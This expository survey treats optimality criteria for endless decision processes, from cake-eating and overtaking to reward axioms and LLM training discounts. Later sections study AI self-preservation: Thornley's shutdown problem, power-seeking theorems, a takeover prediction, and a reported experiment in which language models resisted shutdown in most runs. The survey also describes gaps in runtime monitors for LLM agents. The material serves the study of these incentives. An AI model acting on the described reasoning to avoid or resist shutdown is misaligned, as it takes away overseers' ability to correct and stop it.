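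The other way to keep the original goal is to know something about the process. If a learner knows that p is at least 0.001, it can recognize 1,609 pulls without any effect as an unlucky sample, not a typical one. Earlier algorithms assumed a known minimum transition probability or a known graph of possible transitions. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead use the ε-recurrence time. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has settled into a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice.

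Their algorithm assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to success, which drives it to explore, and it stops when its best policy relies only on well-tested actions. Given the recurrence time, it needs a polynomial number of samples. The recurrence time of the lever process at p = 0.001 is about 2,300 steps for ε = 0.1. A learner that knew only the minimum probability would have to use the general bound of Perez and colleagues, which gives about 18 billion. The learner therefore depends heavily on the quality of this outside knowledge, which it cannot check from a finite sample.

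Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm guesses the minimum transition probability instead of requiring it to be known. At stage k, it assumes that this probability is 2^(−k) and aims for a policy within 2^(−k) of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 2^(−k). For the levers at p = 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 on. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. A finite process also has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is below this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

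The algorithm could get stuck like the Q-learning agent that started with too high an estimate for waiting. Its upper estimate of the probability of success starts at 1 and would stay at 1 in a loop that never leads to the goal. The algorithm therefore merges each loop into a single state and assigns a value of 0 to staying in that state, unless the loop contains a goal state.

In tests on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the learned policy stopped improving at a median of stage 2. In the plotted example, the upper and lower estimates of its value began to converge only around stage 16. The learner thus had an optimal policy long before it could have shown that the policy was optimal. The tests used fewer samples than the theory requires. One benchmark is uninformative because the best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. The theorem doesn't contradict the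 2021 result, because the learner still can't tell which stage is the decisive one.

### Preferring to arrive sooner

If the goal is only to arrive eventually, all policies that are certain to arrive are tied, including very slow ones. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues break the tie without a discount factor, using the overtaking relation from the first section, which compares the probabilities of having arrived by each long horizon. A policy that no other overtakes always has the highest possible probability of eventually arriving. However, their example shows that this criterion is not the same as a preference for speed.

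At the start, the agent chooses between a steady plan and a quick plan. The steady plan succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step. The quick plan succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at each later step. Both plans eventually succeed with probability 1.

| Steps | Steady plan: chance of not having arrived | Quick plan: chance of not having arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
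| 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 53 | 0.00208 | 0.00209 |
| 100 | 0.0000087 | 0.0000148 |

The steady plan overtakes the quick one, but only at step 53, when both have arrived with a probability of about 99.8%. The quick plan takes 6 steps on average and the steady one 9.1. The quick plan also has the higher discounted value, 0.945 against 0.916 at γ = 0.99, and this remains true as γ approaches 1. The overtaking criterion depends only on how fast the chance of not yet having arrived shrinks in the long run, which here is 11% per step for the steady plan and 10% for the quick one. A designer who wants early arrival would do better to minimise the expected time.

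In some processes, every strategy can be overtaken by another. One example is the earlier process with the one-time special action, though the differences between strategies there are very small. After nine steps, every strategy without randomisation that does not use the special action on the ninth step has a probability of 1/512, or 0.001953, of not having reached the target. For an agent that uses the action with probability 0.1 at each step until it has done so, the probability is 0.001911. Every strategy is still certain to reach the target eventually, so the lack of a strategy that cannot be overtaken matters less in practice than a failure to reach the target at all.

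If each action can lead to at most one state besides the target, some deterministic stationary strategy is never overtaken by another deterministic strategy. The proof gives each action a reward of −log(1 − s), where s is its probability of success. The probabilities of failure multiply across steps, so the rewards add, and a higher running total means a lower probability of not having reached the target. In the process above, an ordinary action gives 0.693, the special action 1.386 and the step after it 0, so the special action and the step after it tie with two ordinary actions. A Blackwell-optimal strategy for these rewards is never overtaken by another deterministic strategy. The same results hold for safety goals, where the agent tries to delay a disaster for as long as possible.

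### Agents built on language models

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that temporal logic has become the main language for stating what agents built on large language models (LLMs) may do. These agents call tools, read the results and choose the next call, so each session leaves a log that a formula can be checked against. The survey notes that standard temporal logics assume a system either satisfies a property or does not, while an LLM agent's safety is probabilistic. Signal temporal logic, a widely used variant, has operators with time limits and measures by how much a run satisfies a property.

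In most of this work, the formula applies to a finite log. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) lists eventual task completion among the properties that LTL can express, and checks formulas against the recorded actions of tool-calling agents. Once a session is over, "eventually" can only mean "before the end of the session". While the session is still running, a monitor that has not detected task completion can report only that the task is not complete yet.

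Monitors that work during the run tend to use safety rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that treats a conversation with an LLM as a run and checks rules about what has happened so far. One of the survey's examples is a rule that an alarm must sound within k steps of a drift in the system's behaviour. Because the rule sets a deadline, a finite log is enough to detect a violation. The survey recommends such monitoring as a complement to proofs about the whole system, which are currently impractical for software that contains an LLM.

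*VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor that enforces the written rules attached to an agent's skills. It translates each decision into a question for a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers cannot directly handle arbitrary temporal formulas about infinite runs, so the monitor works with finite logs. It turns an obligation into a condition on a later action, such as requiring the agent to meet the obligation before it releases a document. This catches an agent that releases the document too early, but an agent that never releases it breaks no such rule. Requiring the release by a certain step would close the gap, but someone would have to choose that step.

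The proofs in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) have a similar limit. They show that every run that reaches a designated safe end has complied with its specification throughout. They do not cover an agent that keeps making permitted tool calls forever and so never reaches that end.

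## A fixed stock to be shared over endless time

In most of the earlier examples the agent chose when to act, but in the economists' cake-eating problem it chooses how much to consume at each date. The agent owns a stock of 1 that never grows, and consuming c in a period gives utility √c, so each extra bit consumed in the same period adds less utility. The problem is a simple model of nonrenewable resources such as groundwater and oil. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, credit David Gale's 1967 paper with the finding that a single consumer who does not discount has no optimal plan.

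### Spreading the cake further

Eating the whole cake at once gives a utility of 1. Eating it in equal slices over N periods gives N · √(1/N) = √N, which is 10 for 100 periods and 100 for 10,000. Each of these plans is worse than one with a larger N. But as N grows, the slices shrink to nothing, so the plans converge to never eating, which gives a utility of 0.

Some plans have infinite total utility. If the agent eats 0.61/t² of the cake in period t, it uses up the whole cake, and its utilities of 0.78/t add up to infinity. An agent that throws half the cake away and divides the rest in the same proportions also gets an infinite total, so total utility does not rank the first plan above the second.

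Overtaking does distinguish between these plans, but under it no plan is optimal. If a plan gives two periods different amounts, evening them out raises the running total at every later horizon, because √c flattens as c grows. In the plan above, the first two periods get 0.61 and 0.15, and giving each 0.38 permanently adds 0.06 to the total. An optimal plan would therefore have to give every period the same amount. But any positive amount exhausts the stock after finitely many periods, and eating nothing is worse than any other plan. No plan is optimal under average overtaking or 1-optimality either, because the gain from evening out stays constant.

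Whether an optimal plan exists depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility were c, every plan that finished the cake would have a total utility of 1 and would be optimal. Even with this utility, there may be no optimal plan if the stock can grow. Gale (1968), in *A Mathematical Theory of Optimal Economic Development*, gives an example in which the stock doubles each period the agent saves it. The agent can always eat two units next period instead of one now, so any plan that includes eating can be improved by waiting.

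No plan for the cake comes close to optimal over long horizons either. The best total over T periods is √T. Every plan eats at most 1% of the cake after some period M, which adds at most 0.1√T to its total. The first M periods add at most √M, which becomes negligible relative to √T as T grows. So at long horizons the plan earns at most slightly more than a tenth of the best total, and the same argument with a smaller percentage shows that its share falls to zero. Under average reward all plans are equally good, including eating nothing, because no plan averages more than 1/√T over T periods, and this bound falls to zero.

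### What discounting does to the cake

With weights 1, γ, γ², …, a unique best plan exists. Eating slightly more in period t raises the discounted total at a rate of γ^(t−1)/(2√c) per unit, where c is the amount eaten in that period. At the optimum this rate must be the same in every period, since otherwise moving some consumption from one period to another would raise the total. The amount eaten in period t is therefore proportional to γ^(2t), and because the amounts add up to 1, in each period the agent eats a fraction 1 − γ² of what is left.

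| γ | Share eaten in the first period | Periods until half is gone | Discounted utility | Undiscounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 4 | 2.29 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 35 | 7.09 | 14.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 347 | 22.4 | 44.7 |

The best fraction changes whenever γ changes, so no plan is Blackwell-optimal. In the growing-prize example, by contrast, each date was best over a small range of discount factors.

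The same calculation works for any positive weights. The best plan gives each period a share proportional to the square of its weight, so it exists only if the squared weights have a finite sum. With weights of 1/t, the sum is finite and the first period gets 61% of the cake. Weights of 1/√t also fall to zero, but their squares have an infinite sum, so no best plan exists.

### Rivals at the table

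Without discounting, competition for the stock can restore a solution. Mitra and Sorger let several players consume from one stock and look for an equilibrium in which each takes a fixed fraction of what remains and cannot do better with any other plan, given what the others do. For utility √c, their condition requires at least three players. With exactly three, each takes a quarter of the remaining stock in every period.

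A player who saves a slice loses half of it to the other two, which has the same effect as impatience. So the three eat three quarters of the cake in the first period and 98% within three periods. Each player's utilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. If the three agreed to eat the cake in equal shares over four periods, each would get a total utility of 1.15. An agreement over five periods would be better still, so they would face the lone eater's problem again.

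### Economies that do have a best plan

If the stock is productive, an optimal plan may exist even without discounting, and it is sometimes the limit of the best finite-horizon plans. Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, give a test of whether the limit plan is optimal. They end each plan at a date T, when consumers eat whatever is left. The limit plan passes if, as T grows, its shortfall from the best T-period plan becomes a negligible fraction of that plan's total utility. The cake's limit plan fails because an agent following it eats nothing until date T and then eats everything, for a utility of 1 instead of √T. The loss is 90% at T = 100 and 99% at T = 10,000.

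In the main example, the test succeeds. A capital stock k produces k^α, with α between 0 and 1, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. The best plan saves a constant fraction αγ of output. With α = 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1), the economy saves half of its output and consumption settles at 0.25. At γ = 0.9 it saves 45%, so the first generation consumes more, but consumption settles at 0.2475. At γ = 0.5 it settles at 0.1875.

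A golden-rule stock is one that permits the highest consumption that can last forever. *Non-existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (2016) notes that overtaking-optimal plans need not exist if there is more than one such stock, a fact known since Gale's 1967 paper. In the cake problem, the highest consumption that can last forever is zero. Every stock can support that, so every stock is a golden-rule stock.

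### Conditions on a ranking

One can also start from the properties that a ranking of reward streams should have and ask which criteria have them. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, the published version of his 2020 paper, uses five conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** Raising the reward in one period and lowering it in none makes a stream strictly better.
- **Swapping.** Exchanging the rewards of two periods makes no difference. If the periods are generations, this is equal treatment.
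- **Finite horizons.** If stream u, cut off after n periods, is strictly better than v cut off after n periods for all large n, then u is at least as good as v.
- **Stationarity.** Putting the same first reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
- **Translation.** Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

A sixth, the compensation principle, states that postponing a stream by one period makes no difference if the agent receives the stream's average in the meantime.

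| Criterion | Sensitivity | Swapping | Finite horizons | Stationarity | Translation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average reward | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catching up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average overtaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1-optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
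| Blackwell optimality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Average reward meets the finite-horizon condition only because the condition never applies. Every truncated stream averages 0, so none is strictly better than another. The "yes" for average reward under translation refers to Jonsson's version, which averages the difference between two streams. The translation condition fails if each stream is scored separately by the lower limit of its running average. A steady 0.4 then beats the earlier stream of doubling blocks, which scores 1/3, but subtracting the block stream from both leaves scores of about −0.27 and 0, which reverses the ranking.

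Blackwell optimality fails the swapping condition because a reward of 1 today is better than the same reward tomorrow at every γ below 1. It also fails the finite-horizon condition. Suppose a plan's cumulative lead over doing nothing is −1 after the first step, 0.1 after the second, and then halves at each later step. The plan is ahead at every horizon from the second step on, but its discounted value is negative at every γ below 1 (−0.008 at γ = 0.99).

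Three of the conditions are enough to rule out a best way to eat the cake. By swapping, a reward of 1 in the first period alone is as good as a reward of 1 in the second period alone. By translation, this remains true after adding any other stream to both, so moving reward from one period to another leaves a stream equally good. With sensitivity added, two streams that differ in only finitely many periods rank by their total reward over those periods. Evening out two unequal slices is therefore an improvement under any criterion that meets the three conditions.

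### Jonsson's theorem

Jonsson proves that if a criterion meets the first five conditions, then in a finite process any stationary policy it ranks at least as high as every other stationary policy is also average-overtaking-optimal among stationary policies. The three-state process with alternating incomes shows why, since its second action delays the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … by one step for a payment of c.

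Let c be 0.5, and suppose that a criterion with the five properties ranks the postponement at least as high as the original stream. By stationarity, a second postponement is then also acceptable, and so on up to a tenth. After ten postponements, the agent has collected 5 in payments. But any ten consecutive rewards of the original stream add up to 10, so an agent that never postponed is ahead by exactly 5 at every horizon from step 10 on. The other four properties make a stream with such a lasting lead strictly better, contradicting the assumption. The argument uses ten postponements because after only one, the lead in running totals switches back and forth forever. The same reasoning rules out accepting any payment below 1, and the reverse argument rules out refusing any payment above 1.

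To cover other processes, Jonsson notes that the difference between two streams equals the running lead minus the same lead postponed by one step. By translation, comparing the streams is therefore the same as comparing the lead with the postponed lead. If two stationary policies in a finite process have the same average reward, the lead settles into a repeating pattern, as it does between the alternating incomes. The argument about postponement then shows that the better stream's mean lead cannot be negative, as average overtaking requires. If the averages differ, the five conditions imply that the policy with the higher average is better.

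A criterion can have all five properties in the theorem and still leave a process with no optimal policy. Catching up has all five, yet under it no policy is optimal in the three-state process when c is between 0 and 2. Adding the compensation principle rules out such cases. Jonsson proves that any criterion satisfying sensitivity, translation and compensation must agree with average overtaking on all streams that stationary policies produce in a finite process, and for these an optimal policy always exists.

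The theorem fails in infinite processes, where a 1-optimal policy need not be average-overtaking-optimal. Jonsson could not determine whether it holds in finite processes when policies may depend on the date. He shows that it fails if sensitivity, swapping, stationarity or translation is dropped, but found no example showing that the finite-horizon condition is necessary. The conditions concern only expected rewards, so they do not suit a risk-averse agent. Under sensitivity, for instance, an even chance of 1 or 4 is better than a certain 2.

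*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) derives a reinforcement learner's optimality criterion from a single condition on its preferences about delay. If γ = 1, then for any two histories A and B, a coin toss between "A one step late" and "B on time" must be as good as a toss between "B one step late" and "A on time". If γ = 0.5, the late history must have probability 2/3 in each lottery for the two to be equally good. The agent's preferences over such lotteries determine whether its objective is discounted, total or average reward.

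### Why no score can treat all periods equally

Average overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked, and the discounted sum gives up swapping. No criterion can avoid costs of this kind if it assigns every stream a number. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical score satisfies both sensitivity and swapping, even if every generation's utility is either 0 or 1. The argument has four steps:

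1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each generation. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let A(x) be the stream that gives utility 1 to the generations whose fraction is below x, and 0 to the others. Let B(x) be A(x) with one more generation raised to 1.
2. By sensitivity, B(x) scores higher than A(x), which leaves a gap between the two scores.
3. If y is larger than x, then A(y) has infinitely many more 1s than A(x). After at most one swap it is better than B(x), so the gap for y lies entirely above the gap for x.
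4. Each gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Tjalling Koopmans saw the difficulty in 1960. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, quote his remark that the real numbers do not have enough room to label every level of satisfaction if the agent is neutral about timing. His conditions, which include stationarity, lead to a discounted sum.

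In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking, even one not defined by a score, satisfies sensitivity, swapping and continuity together. Continuity means that sufficiently small changes in all periods never reverse a strict preference. It would make every stream as good as some constant stream, whose level could then serve as a score, but Basu and Mitra's proof rules out such a score.

Without continuity, the axiom of choice (a principle that lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without constructing it) implies that complete rankings with equal treatment and sensitivity exist. But Jonsson cites a 2010 proof by Luc Lauwers that nobody can define one explicitly, even for streams of 0s and 1s. Anyone who wants an explicit ranking with both properties must therefore leave some streams unranked. This matters less in finite processes, because average overtaking ranks every pair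 of streams that stationary policies produce in them.

### Should later generations count for less?

Many economists have shared Ramsey's objection to discounting other people's well-being. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination, and Roy Harrod later described it as "a polite expression for rapacity". According to HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*, Arthur Pigou regarded impatience as a personal weakness that should not affect judgements about what society ought to do. Discounting at 5% a year reduces a loss of $1 trillion in 200 years to about $58 million today. If each period of the cake problem is a generation, the discounted plan for γ = 0.9 gives the first generation about a billion times as much as the hundredth.

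One argument for discounting is that people are impatient, so a planner who ignores their impatience overrides their wishes. This has some force if we read Ramsey's economy as a single family whose parents leave bequests, an interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* attributes to James Meade. But a person's impatience about their own life is a poor guide to weighing one person against another. *Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model* (2013) uses one discount rate within lives and another between generations. In its model, only the rate between generations affects the path of total consumption, so a planner can respect individual impatience and still treat generations equally.

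A stronger argument is that equal weights can demand too much of the present generation. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of utility to raise every later generation's utility by 0.0001. Without discounting, the sacrifice is worth making because the total gain exceeds the loss after 10,000 generations. At γ = 0.99, the gain per generation would have to exceed about 0.01. In Gale's economy with a doubling stock, each generation does better, with equal weights, by passing everything on, but if all of them do so, nobody ever eats. These examples give a reason to limit what a generation must sacrifice, but discounting is a crude way to do it because it also gives less weight to harms that the present generation imposes on later ones.

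The lack of a best plan is a weaker argument for discounting. A society that does not discount can still compare plans, and can see that sharing the cake over 200 generations is better than sharing it over 100. It only has to accept that every plan can be improved on.

Critics of discounting accept one reason for it, which is that future people might not exist. Cai and Nitta quote Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, which rejects any other uncertainty about the future as a reason to discount. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the discount factor is γ = 0.999. The best plan then gives the first generation 0.2% of the cake and the hundredth 0.16%, which is close to equal treatment.

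This solution depends on the risk staying constant. If humanity has a positive chance of lasting forever, the weights do not approach zero, so the sum of their squares is infinite and again no plan is best. The sum is also infinite if the chance of surviving to period t is 1/√t, even though extinction is then certain.

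## An agent that can finish now or carry on indefinitely

In the cake problem, the weights on later periods determined how much the agent left for later. They can also determine whether an agent ever stops. Suppose a reinforcement learner can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or earn nothing for five steps and then 0.05 at every later step. With discount factor γ, finishing is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0.05γ⁵/(1−γ).

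| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Worth of carrying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.30 | Finish |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.77 | Finish |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.02 | Carry on |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.75 | Carry on |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 49.75 | Carry on |

Discounting favours carrying on only for γ above about 0.959. Without discounting, the running totals are equal after 25 steps, and the agent that carried on is ahead from step 26 onward. It also averages 0.05 per step, compared with 0 for the agent that finished. Average reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality therefore all favour carrying on, however large the finishing reward is. If the finishing reward were 1,000, the totals would be equal after 20,005 steps, and discounting would favour carrying on only for γ above about 0.99995.

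### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). A constant wage paid forever is therefore worth as much as the same wage paid for 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting, and this number of steps is the usual measure of a discounting agent's effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps account for 63% of the total weight. Hutter's measure, the number of initial steps that account for half of the weight, is about 0.69 times as long.

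The horizon gives a quick estimate of what an agent will do. Carrying on breaks even after 25 steps, so the agent should carry on if its horizon is longer than about 25 steps. The exact threshold is 24.6. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066, so a prize of 1,000 at that distance is worth 6.6, which is more than the finishing reward.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

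A constant chance of ending after each step works like a discount factor. If the agent does not discount but the process has a 1% chance of ending after each step, carrying on is worth 4.75, the same as at γ = 0.99. This changes the result under every undiscounted criterion. Under total reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality, the agent should finish if the finishing reward is above 4.75. Average reward no longer distinguishes between the choices, because the process is certain to end and every policy averages 0.

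Even a tiny risk at each step limits the value of carrying on. At one in a million, the limit is about 50,000. If the agent also discounts, its discount factor is multiplied by the probability of avoiding the risk at each step. An agent with γ = 0.965 carries on when there is no risk, but a 1% risk per step lowers the combined factor to about 0.955, so the agent finishes.

The ceiling disappears if the agent has any chance of lasting forever. An agent that is 99% sure of the 1% risk, but gives a 1% probability to there being no risk, expects an average of 0.0005 per step from carrying on, so it should again refuse any finishing reward, however large. The same is true if the risk is real but falls fast enough over time.

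A preference for early rewards and a risk of ending give the same sums, but they differ once the agent can influence the risk. Halving the 1% risk raises the value of carrying on from 4.75 to 9.75, so an undiscounted agent should give up to 5 for that reduction. If the risk is that somebody switches the agent off, the agent has a reason to make that less likely.

### Keeping options open

How common such a reason is depends on the rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study this for finite processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For any reward function, they consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the other. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, and like any other state it may give a reward at every step.

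Suppose the agent can shut down, or go through a corridor to one of nine rooms and stay there. If all rewards differ, shutting down is average-optimal only when the off state has a higher reward than every room, which is true for one in ten ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run behaviours, if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Since an agent that shuts down has only one long-run behaviour, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reassignments of rewards make it average-optimal not to die at once, because dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable.

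This theorem does not hold for Blackwell optimality, because average reward does not depend on the rewards collected on the way. Suppose there is only one room, and that one of the four states (start, off state, corridor and room) has reward 0 per step while the other three have reward 1.

| State that pays 0 | Under average reward | For every γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Off state | Carry on | Carry on |
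| Room | Shut down | Shut down |
| Corridor | Tie | Shut down |
| Start | Tie | Tie |

Under average reward, each choice is strictly better in one of the three cases, and they tie in the third. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of shutting down, however close γ is to 1, because an agent that carries on loses a step of reward in a corridor that gives none. Shutting down is then better in two cases and carrying on in one.

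Turner and colleagues prove a separate result that holds for every γ, including the limit as γ approaches 1, which amounts to Blackwell optimality. It requires the behaviours available after one action to include a step-by-step copy of those available after the other. The corridor environment does not meet this condition, because the agent can stay in the off state but not in the corridor. If it could stay in both, swapping their rewards would turn any reward function that favoured shutting down into one that favoured carrying on. Turner and colleagues note that such exact symmetries are hard to satisfy, whereas many ordinary environments meet the conditions of the average-reward theorem.

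Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the reward per step that an agent can expect from then on under its best policy, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, and a state where the agent can stay or move to one other state that it can't leave has power 2/3. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power in the limit as γ approaches 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. They leave the connection between average optimality and optimality at such γ to future work.

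These theorems concern optimal policies in finite processes whose state the agent can see, and learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes part of this limitation by extending the results to a wide range of decision procedures. A more serious limitation is that the theorems count reassignments of reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most reassignments reveal little about how a given agent will behave. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes much further than the theorems and predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world.

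### What a patient agent will pay to stay on

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* relates patience to shutdown without counting reward functions. The agent in his example discovers facts and can be shut down with a button. He argues that any useful agent should be patient enough to prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. A discounting agent has this preference if γ is above about 0.495. Suppose a last step with no discoveries adds nothing. The agent is then indifferent between stopping right after it finds 50 facts at step 1 and stopping after one more, fruitless step. It prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to either of these. So it will forgo 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown before step 2.

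Thornley's general theorem covers agents whose preferences are complete (they rank every pair of options, possibly as equal), transitive and independent of the other options available, and that satisfy one more technical condition. Whenever such an agent shows patience in a trade-off between earlier and later rewards, it will give up reward either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

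For the agent that receives a reward of 0.05 per step, preventing an imminent, permanent shutdown is worth 0.05γ/(1−γ). This value rises from 0.45 at γ = 0.9 to 4.95 at γ = 0.99 and 49.95 at γ = 0.999. If the reward were −0.05 per step instead, being switched off would be worth the same amounts to the agent.

Thornley considers training impatient agents with discounted rewards and calls the idea promising, but impatience makes an agent less useful. At γ = 0.9, the agent would give up at most 0.45 in reward to stay on, and it would prefer a reward of 1 now to 100 in fifty steps. The approach works only if interfering with the button always loses the agent more reward than it would give up to stay on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that act on their own, restates this trade-off between usefulness and the incentive to manipulate the button.

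Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to stop. Such an agent may also care whether it disobeys a request, which violates one of that theorem's conditions. The patience theorem does not use that condition, but the point about evidence still applies to it. If a request makes the later steps look bad, a patient agent will accept a loss to be shut down, which is harmless if the request was justified.

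Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in a situation its training did not cover. If the learned rewards make shutting down optimal, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down suboptimal, provided γ is high enough. For example, if the swap leaves the off state with 0 and the other state with 1 per step, and the agent must first receive −10 at each of five steps to get there, carrying on is better for γ above about 0.981. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that shutdown is unlikely if training makes all such reward functions equally probable. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, because trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar new cases.

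Another approach gives up complete preferences. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between finishing now and carrying on, and the training encourages it to choose each length equally often. In small grid worlds the agents came close to doing so while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that such an agent can lose arbitrarily many coins compared with one that maximises coins. If the short history offers 1 coin and the long one 100, it averages 50.5 coins instead of 100.

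Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models, so unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour. The experiments did not test whether more patient systems resist more.

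### An axiom about delay

Reinforcement learning usually starts from what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, whose condition on delay appeared in the last section, gives the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

Four of its five conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. Preferences between lotteries over histories must be complete, transitive, continuous and unaffected by mixing the same third option into both lotteries. These conditions give each history a utility, and the reward for a step can then be the resulting change in utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the fifth condition, on delay, is also necessary. It requires that putting a given step in front of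 two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of histories.

A deadline violates this condition. Suppose finishing within three steps is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Delaying a finish from step 1 to step 2 loses nothing, which requires a factor of 1, but delaying it from step 3 to step 4 loses everything, which requires a factor of 0. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on a clock.

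The discount factor may differ from step to step, such as 0 for the step that finishes the task and 0.99 for steps with a 1% risk of ending. Pitis argued in 2019 that a single fixed discount factor cannot express all the preferences one might consider rational. A designer who states a goal as a reward therefore also has to specify these factors, which in the example determine whether the agent finishes or carries on.

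The paper's conditions cover only finite histories, so it also assumes that one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high at every sufficiently long horizon. If all the factors are 1, the agent must therefore carry on, whatever the finishing reward is. The two alternating income streams from an earlier section remain unranked, even though the preferences over finite histories are complete.

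The completeness assumption is open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis rules out incomparable goals. Thornley's patience theorem also assumes completeness, so a designer who rejects the assumption avoids the theorem but gives up the usual justification for a single reward signal.

### How language models are trained

Language model training mostly avoids the problem of endless behaviour because a response always ends after finitely many tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. If the only reward comes at the end, the return then equals that reward, whatever the length of the response. A correct answer after 100 tokens earns the same return as one after 10,000, so the agent has no incentive to stop early. This resembles the earlier example of a reward of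 1 that an agent could collect at any time, except that a response cannot go on forever.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that models trained to reason at length may need a discount, because they can produce very long answers even to trivial questions. Suppose a system samples several answers of 1,000 tokens each, each answer is right with probability 0.1, and the system can recognise a right answer. Without discounting, more samples are always better, and 30 samples succeed with probability 0.96. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 per token, seven samples give the highest score. The paper also proposes training one model with several discount factors, each paired with a prompt, such as a request to work quickly or to take as much time as needed.

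Designers can also subtract a small penalty for each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for discounting instead, because a penalty can trap the learner in poor behaviour. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, a correct answer worth 1 has a negative total if it takes more than 2,000 tokens, so the model does better by giving up at once. Under discounting, a correct answer always scores above 0, but the score can be too small to guide learning. At γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer after 5,000 tokens is worth only 0.007. The paper warns that accuracy may suffer when the necessary reasoning is longer than the horizon.

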